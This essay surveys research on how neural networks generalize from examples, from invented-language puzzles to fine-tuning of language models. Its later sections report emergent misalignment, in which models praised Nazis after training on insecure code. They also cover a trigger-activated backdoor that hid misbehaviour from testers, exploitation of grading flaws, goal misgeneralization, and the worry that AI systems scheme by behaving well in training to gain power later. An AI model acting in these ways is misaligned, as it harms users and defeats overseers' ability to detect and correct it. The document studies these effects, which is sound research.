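To answer this challenge, Lake and Baroni gave people and a network the same test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions in an invented language, where each instruction stood for a row of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" tripled the circle before it, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. People then interpreted ten new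 instructions, some longer than any they had studied.

People gave the expected answer 80.7% of the time, and their mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of their mistakes, people gave one circle per word, as if "fep" were the name of another colour. They also sometimes kept the circles in word order when "kiki" should have swapped them.

To see these biases more directly, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without any examples. Any answer was therefore valid, yet 17 of the 29 people gave each word its own colour and kept the circles in the order of the words.

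The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. For the open-ended guesses, they trained a network of the same design on people's answers. The table compares people's answers with answers sampled from the networks' output probabilities.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
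| Expected answers longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistakes with one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Mistakes with "kiki" that kept the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |
| Open-ended guesses: one circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Open-ended guesses: kept the word order | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Open-ended guesses: a different answer for each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

The best version of the network got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer. Instructions that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the network, with a correlation of 0.79.

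The network made human-like mistakes because Lake and Baroni had trained it to. For 20% of the practice queries, they replaced the right answer with one based on the mistakes people made, such as giving one circle per word. The experiment therefore shows that training can reproduce human biases that researchers have already identified, but not that a network will develop them when it is trained only on right answers.

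The open-ended guesses are better evidence that a network can learn biases nobody has listed. Lake and Baroni trained the network on some people's guesses and tested it on other people's, and it predicted those much better than a hand-written model of the three known biases did. But they report that the network missed finer details of human bias that its training had not covered.

Networks may show some human-like effects without being trained on human answers. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a meta-trained network could handle new combinations of colours and animals, and did so better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. People show the same advantage.

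### Just outside the practice tasks

Lake and Baroni's network has trouble with rules that differ only slightly from those it practised. In the practice tasks, each rule produced between two and eight circles. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) changed the number in the rule "repeat three times". The network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once, which means leaving it unchanged.

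Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network on shorter and longer rules, but none of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. They didn't give people this test but expect that people would easily learn to do it.

The network was also unreliable within the range it was trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 random instructions from the grammar people had learned, using every possible assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 right and always got 25 wrong. For the other 24, whether it was right depended on the assignment. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green but only 16% when it meant yellow. This version was trained only on right answers, so these mistakes did not come from training on human errors.

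In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out that the original validation tasks were less new than they seemed. Ignoring the names of words and colours, they found that 179 of the 200 tasks used a combination of rules that also appeared in training. The network might therefore have recalled a familiar combination and only worked out which word stood for which rule. In one task, it got 41% of the queries right, often treating a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "three times".

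Lake and Baroni had already accepted part of this objection. They wrote that their method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but that it will not by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond such tasks. On two standard benchmarks, their networks had error rates below 1% on new words and new combinations of words, but failed every test that required longer outputs or certain new sentence structures.

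Irie and Lake also accept this limit and suggest that overcoming it may require larger models and more varied practice. They note that language models may already get some of this practice from ordinary text, because a passage that introduces a new term and then uses it in a new phrase is a small meta-learning task. But more text did not solve the problem for GPT-4, a model now several generations old. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, it scored 58% on the invented-word task in Lake and Baroni's own tests.

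Meta-learning can at least work for other kinds of tasks. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to puzzles with coloured grids. In one puzzle, objects with a particular shape had to rotate, those with a particular colour had to move right, and those with a particular neighbour had to grow to the left. Twelve examples showed these changes singly and in pairs, and the network then had to apply all three at once. It had never practised the combinations used in the test.

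A network with 5.7 million weights solved 78% of the puzzles, while o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each solved less than 3%. Across four ways of dividing the puzzles into training and test sets, the small network averaged 87%. Its average fell to 21% without the examples that showed changes in pairs, so it could rarely work out the full combination from single changes alone. The researchers had trained it specifically for these puzzles, so the result shows that the training method works in a second domain, but not that practice in one domain helps in another.

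Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, and that matching people's behaviour doesn't provide one. Someone who only wants a useful network may not need an explanation, but without one it is hard to predict where human-like behaviour will stop. For example, nobody who had seen only the network's perfect score would have guessed that it couldn't repeat a circle nine times.

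### What a network takes from its practice

A network can do well on its training tasks without learning what its designers intended. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues studied this problem using a game in which players turn over tiles on a grid to find a hidden pattern. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (2022), they had meta-trained networks play the game and also predict an encoding of either people's written descriptions of the patterns or short computer programs that generated them.

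Both kinds of extra training made the networks play more like people. Descriptions generated from a template helped less, as did programs that could not define new reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the abstraction in the descriptions and programs made the networks' play more human-like. For example, a person might summarize many tiles at once by calling a pattern "a staircase".

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023) then tested whether networks learn such abstractions from playing the game alone. It used some patterns made from abstract rules and others that only had similar statistics. The second kind were new grids generated from the predictions of a network trained to predict each tile from the others.

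People did better on the patterns with real rules, while the networks typically did better on the imitations. The networks were trained on tasks built from rules, yet apparently learned mostly which tiles tend to go together. The training was itself an underspecified task, since a player could find the right tiles using either the rules or these statistics.

Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried to control more precisely what a network learns. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), they started with a prior that favours simple languages, where a language is a set of strings that follow a rule. Someone who sees a, aa and aaa could infer "any number of a's" or "one to three a's", and a preference for simplicity favours the first.

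McCoy and Griffiths used a different kind of meta-learning from Lake and Baroni's:

1. Draw a language from the prior, so that simple ones come up more often.
2. Train the network on a few strings from that language.
3. Test it on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the starting weights so that the same brief training would have worked better, then repeat with another language.

The network starts each new language with weights that make the language easy to learn, and those weights continue to change as it learns. It learned new languages from a few examples about as well as an earlier Bayesian program did. Unlike that program, it could also learn from ordinary English text.

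McCoy and Griffiths describe this as distilling a prior into a network. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the network acquires the prior. They created 5,000 languages of varying complexity and trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. If the networks had learned a preference for simplicity or complexity, the second group should have generalized worse, but both groups did about equally well.

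They also trained networks on just one language each. This is a poor way to convey a prior over many languages, but some of these networks did as well as those trained on all 5,000. One useful language consisted of strings such as abc and aabbcc, with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. Languages that could be learned without counting or remembering earlier symbols gave little benefit.

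Goodale and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned reusable mechanisms, such as a way to count. To test this, they repeated the experiment with GRUs, which earlier research had found unable to count the way LSTMs can. The practice did not help the GRUs.

The evidence for reusable mechanisms is good but indirect, because the researchers did not look for counters inside the networks. Several of their test languages also required counting, which favoured networks that had learned to count. A preference for simplicity might matter more in other tasks. Still, a designer who believes that a network has learned to prefer simple rules may be wrong even if the network performs as expected. The difference would matter in a new task where counting gives a more complicated answer, because a network that reuses counters might still count.

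### Teaching networks what people find similar

Another approach is to teach networks the human sense of similarity that Quine described. Suppose a chemist shows an alchemist a few samples of metals and asks for more. If the alchemist groups substances by colour and shine, they may see a lump of gold and pick pyrite (fool's gold), which is not a metal. They would learn much more from each sample if they grouped substances as the chemist does.

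Ilia Sucholutsky and Griffiths analysed this idea in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023). A simplified version of their argument considers a teacher and a learner who each judge which of two things is more like a third. If both answers are equally common and the two agree with probability *p*, then the learner's answer provides this much information about the teacher's:

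information in bits = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If they always agree, the learner's answer provides one bit of information. It provides about 0.53 bits if they agree 90% of the time, and none if they agree half the time. A learner who agrees only 10% of the time also provides about 0.53 bits, because one can reverse the answers. An alchemist who consistently grouped substances in the opposite way could therefore learn from the chemist too, after discovering the reversal.

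Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted that networks with intermediate agreement with people would learn worst from a few examples, and they found this U-shaped pattern across 491 vision networks. The networks that agreed most with people also performed better on difficult photographs and unfamiliar styles of picture. The researchers conclude that agreement with people is often enough for a network to learn well from few examples, but isn't necessary. The U shape means that making a network slightly more human-like could make it learn worse.

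In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks to match human judgments of similarity. They started with people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures and adjusted a "teacher" network to make similar choices. They then used the teacher to generate similarity judgments for a much larger collection of pictures, and fine-tuned other networks to match those judgments. This gave the networks far more training data than people's choices alone could have provided.

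The aim was to capture similarity at several levels. People see two breeds of dog as alike, but they also see a dog as more like a fish than like a chair. Ordinary vision networks often miss these broader relations. After fine-tuning, the networks matched people's choices better and were more often unsure about the cases people were unsure about. They also generalized better on several standard tests, including learning from few examples and recognizing unusual pictures.

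But a better match on similarity does not guarantee a better match on learning. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2024), Can Demircan and colleagues had people learn either to sort natural pictures into categories or to predict a number that depended on what the pictures showed. They trained simple learning models on each of 86 pretrained networks' representations of the same pictures, and compared the models' choices with people's, trial by trial.

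Networks pretrained on more data predicted people's choices better, as did networks that had learned to match pictures with text. Demircan and colleagues also tried three sets of representations that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgments. None consistently predicted people's learning better than the unadjusted versions.

These findings are compatible with those of Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose newer method might also do better on Demircan and colleagues' tasks. People's similarity judgments show which differences they generally notice, but in a learning task they have to find out which of those differences matter for that task. A network could match those judgments and still adjust its answers faster or slower than a person as the examples come in.

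### Data, objective or architecture?

Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer design in several ways, so their comparisons separate these influences fairly directly. The score below is the logarithm of the probability that each version gave to people's answers on the invented-word test, so closer to zero is better. Guessing at random would score −1,927.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Practice tasks that only required copying an answer from the examples | −1,586 |
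| The 14 study instructions, with no practice tasks | −1,265 |
| Practice at combining words, with only right answers | −497 |
| Practice at combining words, with some human-like mistakes | −358 |

The first and third versions saw the same study examples, but the third had to answer new queries as well as copy old answers. This extra requirement made by far the largest difference, while adding human-like mistakes made a smaller one. The version with no practice tasks got none of the test instructions right in any of its ten runs, so the transformer's design alone was not enough.

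Recent research on language models also shows that the form of the right answers matters. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) wanted models to draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence, such as judging an athlete's strength from a few matches. They had a language model invent more than 10,000 scenarios and write a program for each that described how the evidence might have arisen. Running each program gave the probability of every possible answer.

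Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller language models to reproduce these probabilities. Before training, one model favoured multiples of ten when asked for a number from 0 to 100. Afterwards, its answers were closer to the programs' on new kinds of scenarios, and its estimates in sports scenarios were closer to people's. Training on the full set of probabilities worked better than training on the average alone. Because the training probabilities came from programs, not people, the models may have become more human-like simply by reasoning better about uncertainty.

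Architecture also has an effect, as the difference between LSTMs and GRUs shows. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* found that even a small change to a transformer can matter. The researchers tuned the simple functions that transform signals inside the network, using just 128 numbers, and then trained new networks with them. Networks tuned for a dataset learned it better than standard ones on all seven datasets tested, but those tuned for mathematics did worse than standard ones on ordinary language and code. This suggests that a single fixed bias is unlikely to be best for everything a language model has to learn, though the study did not compare the networks with people.

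The evidence suggests that the most effective way to make a capable network more human-like is through its training data and objective, though its architecture limits what it can learn from them. The best results come from tasks where researchers already know which human choices they want and can generate plenty of training examples. Researchers are much less able to instil a human bias they haven't measured, or to be confident that a network will keep a bias when a new task differs from its training.

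## Do fine-tuned models extend examples of conduct as people expect?

Examples of conduct can be as underspecified as examples of daxes. A thousand polite, accurate answers fit both "tell the truth" and "say what the reader will approve of", which differ only when the truth is unwelcome.

A simple video game shows how this can go wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained networks to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and the optimizer strengthens those that earn a reward. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth ten. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

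The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal.

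Placing the coin at a random spot in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. The ambiguity was harder to remove in a maze. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

A few informative levels may not be enough, partly because ordinary training maximizes average reward. If only one level in a thousand distinguishes the two goals, an agent that always goes right loses at most about 0.1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimize its worst regret instead, where regret is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. The agent then can't neglect the rare level. In simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust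 than ordinary training but did not always find the ideal policy.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes closely resembles the dax puzzle. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour, whereas people extending a name usually go by shape. The researchers did not test people, who might also go by colour when looking for a target in a maze.

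### From insecure code to praise for Hitler

Language models can extend bad examples much further than people expect. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to simple programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. When the researchers asked about other subjects, the models sometimes praised Nazis or said they wanted to harm people. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

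The effect appeared in several families of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. GPT-4o gave troubling answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, according to *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a news report reposted by Kowatek.

Two controls help explain the result. In one, the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, and training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible. In the other, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, it behaved normally unless the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't use the trigger would have noticed nothing wrong.

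The researchers discovered the effect by chance. Before publishing it, they gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising they would find each. Boing Boing (2025) quotes the team as saying that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking in advance prevented people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the results. But the respondents only rated their surprise, and they might have done better or worse if they had predicted the model's answers themselves.

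Other training data had stronger effects. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. In a later experiment, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports, using 168 questions outside the training topics. Most of each model's answers still did not count as misaligned.

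### Old bird names

A model can also generalize in surprising ways from harmless examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model began to answer other questions as if it were in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would" both fit every training example, and the model often followed the second.

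Betley's team found a much weaker effect in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues strengthened it in two small open-weight models by adding training examples with modern bird names. In the training data, "Michael" got obsolete names when he asked about birds, while "James" or "Alice" got names still in use. With 600 obsolete names and no modern ones, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's other questions sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised this to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, but the rate stayed low for other users.

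The obsolete names alone did not show whether the old style depended on the subject being birds or on Michael asking. The modern names ruled out birds, much as a purple circle labelled fep rules out shape as the basis for the label. But they also made the models extend the old style more widely, though nothing in the data indicated that the models should use it when Michael asked about other subjects.

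### Giving the same answers on request

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a way to prevent unwanted generalization. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the same bad answers in the training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers and colleagues.

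*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully, as they might if praised for real bullying. A more mechanical explanation is that an instruction asking for the behaviour makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training changes it less. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out a behaviour more strongly before training also tended to inoculate better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

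Small differences in wording matter too. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, instructions that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while those that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

Inoculation makes bad behaviour less common by default, but prompts can still bring it out. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where a model learns a new word for the inoculating context, mentioning "quarantine" in the prompt raised misalignment from 0.17 to 0.37 on questions outside the training domain. Negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code", which a person would be unlikely to take as permission to misbehave, could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code.

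The prompts that bring the behaviour back may be hard to recognize from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the model's internal activity and its activity during training predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. This result is a correlation for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show that the similar activity causes the misbehaviour.

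Adding good examples can also make an inoculated model more misaligned under the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on an inoculation prompt paired with answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded. When they mixed in ordinary answers with an ordinary prompt, misalignment rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but did not change under the ordinary one. As with the bird names, the model learned from the contrast when to behave differently.

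### What sort of character would say this?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a single explanation for these results. To predict text written by and about people, a network has to learn how different characters think and speak. According to their persona selection model, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which then largely determines how an AI assistant behaves.

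This gives a way to predict the effect of a training example: ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is trustworthy rather than malicious, and that a trustworthy programmer would introduce a particular kind of flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One flawed answer lowers the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second lowers them to about 1 to 25. But if the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1, which is the persona selection model's explanation of inoculation.

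The example works well because it has only two characters. Insecure code might also come from someone careless, who would be no more likely than anyone else to praise Hitler. To predict which character's probability will rise most, a developer would need to know how probable each one was in the network before fine-tuning, and there is no simple way to measure that. The persona selection model therefore makes emergent misalignment understandable, but a developer can't use it to predict exactly what will happen.

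Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, but not on examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German. This makes sense if training teaches the model facts about a character it can then play.

The networks' internal activity also provides evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied patterns of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when it was emergently misaligned. The most influential pattern was also active when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters, and adjusting it could increase or reduce misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns form early in pretraining and can still steer the fully trained model.

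Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Language models sometimes say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Some near-gibberish strings can also make them comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that here the network is trying to play the Assistant but doing it badly. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one could call almost any strange behaviour a bad performance.

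They also ask whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in an AI assistant. The network might have its own goals and play the Assistant to achieve them, or it might only simulate characters and have no goals. Between these possibilities, it might have learned a simple mechanism for switching characters that serves a goal none of the characters has.

Networks can learn to pursue goals without characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues give the example of programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They expect that much more training after pretraining could make their model less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this in 2025.

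One experiment is hard to explain if a trained model only predicts text. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the model preferred and one it tended to avoid. In one version, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained network behind it usually gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user.

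### Does the model switch characters?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that a model takes on an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they compared a model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training questions. The more similar the activity, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

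Li and colleagues found no such pattern when they used a prompt to make a model act evil. They also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, which cut misalignment by about half on average.

These results count against a complete switch of character, but they count less against the weaker claim that the Assistant becomes more like a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training. The models' dependence on format still departs from how people judge character, since a person judging someone by their medical advice would probably reach much the same verdict whether the advice came as a sentence or as a program.

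Other surface features can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed enough to undo emergent misalignment. Much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers removed the difference in length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character could make it speak fluently as that character while hardly changing what it internally treated as true. Emergent misalignment changed what the model treated as true much more broadly. "Taking on a persona" may therefore describe at least two different changes, even when the resulting answers look alike.

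### Human-like, predictable, both or neither?

The persona selection model implies that a network generalizes from examples of conduct more like someone reading about that conduct than someone practising it. A programmer who practised writing insecure code would not normally start praising Hitler. But someone who read about a programmer secretly sabotaging customers' software might expect the programmer to do other bad things. Emergent misalignment may therefore resemble how people judge others, even though it is unlike how they learn.

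The researchers in the survey could not predict the result. The effect of "You write secure code" on an inoculated model also seems neither human-like nor predictable. In CoinRun, by contrast, a designer who notices that the coin is always on the right can easily foresee that a network may learn to go right instead of going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested only networks, so it is unknown whether a person trained in the same way would also run past the coin.

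An explanation that seems obvious in hindsight can also fail as a prediction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal because of the regions' reputations.

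On nine political questions chosen beforehand, both copies' answers moved away from the original model's, but in similar ways. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The fine-tuning may have just taught them to express opinions or made them less coherent. This was a small study of one model, with about a hundred examples per copy, but it shows that asking what sort of person would give an answer does not always predict the result of fine-tuning.

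### What people infer from one answer

People who use a model also have to generalize from the answers they have seen to questions they have not yet asked. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate.

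For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to matter and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

They then used these predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models:

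score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that the answer will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers, as a cautious user would. A user with a given α relies on the model only when *b* is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best at the 50% threshold (0.569) but worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca did best (0.392). The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models and use them for questions the models get wrong. In one case, people became more confident in Llama-2 70B after it correctly tracked which position a football player ended up in, but it then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

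The differences at the 99% threshold are small, all eight models are now old, and participants made each estimate after seeing a single answer. The study also concerns whether models answer correctly, not how they behave. But people could make the same mistake about conduct. The more often they see a model behave well, the more readily they may trust it in situations they haven't checked.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

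Newer studies have tested forecasts of conduct directly, mostly forecasts made by models or formulas. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three language models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how 23 other traits changed. They compared several ways of forecasting these side effects. The table shows the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured changes.

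| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

The forecast from human psychology used Claude's estimates of how traits go together in people, so mistakes in those estimates may have lowered its score. Some results contradicted the forecast. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive", partly because it doesn't explain why different methods of bringing out the same trait have different side effects.

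A fine-tuned model's behaviour is hard to predict from the meaning of its examples alone, partly because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the examples are about. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to move back towards its pretrained version, which made it show less concern for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests.

A forecast can also be right about the direction of a change but far off on its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended behaviour before fine-tuning. In one test, the method predicted that the behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but it appeared 63.4% of the time. Simple checks of the data's keywords and meaning predicted no change.

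More information can make a forecast less accurate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models predict how far a network's training error would fall, which should be easier than predicting its conduct. When Claude Opus 5 saw only the error curve for one group of networks, it typically predicted 0.67 times the improvement that occurred. When it was also told how many times the networks would go through their data, it typically predicted 2.7 times the improvement, apparently because it expected them to memorize the data.

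The most accurate forecasts start from measured behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates of bad answers in the trained subject and the new one followed roughly the same line across models:

*z*(new subject) = intercept + slope × *z*(trained subject)

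The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the intercept were −0.5 and the slope 0.7, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would have a *z* of 0.2 for home repairs, which means it would give unsafe answers to about 58% of home repair questions.

A line fitted to the results of four of the models typically explained 94% of the variation in the fifth model's results for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. Changing only the network's last three layers made the line for unsafe answers less steep, so well-trained models could learn to give unsafe answers in one subject with less spread to others.

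With these forecasts, a developer can check a model that is already fine-tuned by measuring its behaviour in one subject and estimating its behaviour in others. But to fit the line used for the forecasts, someone first has to fine-tune other models on similar data and measure their behaviour in the new subject.

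## Does the hope that AI will extend human intentions depend on shared biases?

Someone who asks an assistant to clear out a shared folder rarely says to keep a colleague's half-finished report, but a human assistant would usually leave it alone. Many people hope that AI systems will fill such gaps in the same way. According to one argument, this may depend on networks having human biases. Here, a network's policy means everything it would do in every situation it might meet.

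1. The examples and instructions used in training fit many policies, which disagree on new cases.
2. The network's inductive biases decide which of these policies it learns.
3. The intended extension reflects human biases, because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them.
4. Therefore, a network will follow the intended extension only if its biases agree with human ones where it matters.

The first premise is well supported. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes networks that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained to get their training examples right and other examples wrong. In one illustration, these networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. So policies that fit the examples and fail elsewhere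 exist, often close to the one that training finds.

The second premise overstates the role of biases. Biases select only among the policies that fit the data, and a single example, such as a purple circle labelled "fep", can rule out the policy a network would otherwise learn. Chance also matters, since some transformers learned opposite grammatical rules from the same data.

The third premise is only partly true. Wason's rule was not the one his students' biases suggested, and in the original dax puzzle the experimenters counted colour as correct while expecting people to go by shape. Sometimes the intention doesn't determine a single answer. The two researchers who extended the same coloured-grid puzzle differently had seen the same examples, so no bias could have matched them both.

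If "agree" only means that the network gives the intended answers in the cases that matter, the conclusion is true but just restates what success would be. If "agree" means that the network has the same general leanings as people, the conclusion is a real claim about networks, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because two learners with different leanings can arrive at the same policy. For example, a network might sort fruit by colour because colour is easy to read from pixels, and a grocer because colour shows ripeness.

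### "The way humans want"

Belrose and Pope were writing about a more specific worry, that advanced AI systems will become schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* had set out a counting argument for this worry. A very wide range of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while a non-scheming system needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so training seems more likely to produce one.

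Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. The sum can be any of 19,999 numbers, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. Yet real networks learn to solve new problems.

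Some commenters on the essay answered that the result depends on what one counts. Suppose a program is a string of *n* binary digits, and a rule needs *k* of them, leaving the rest free to take any value. Then:

number of programs that follow the rule = 2^(*n* − *k*)

If programs are 20 binary digits long, a rule that needs five of those digits has 32,768 programs, and a rule that needs 15 has only 32. Simple rules therefore have more programs, much as they occupy larger regions of a network's weight space, so counting programs doesn't predict that networks will fail at addition. It doesn't predict that they will follow human intentions either, because the intended rule may not be the simplest. Belrose and Pope add that "simple" is ambiguous here, since a rule that seems simple to a person may not be one that training favours.

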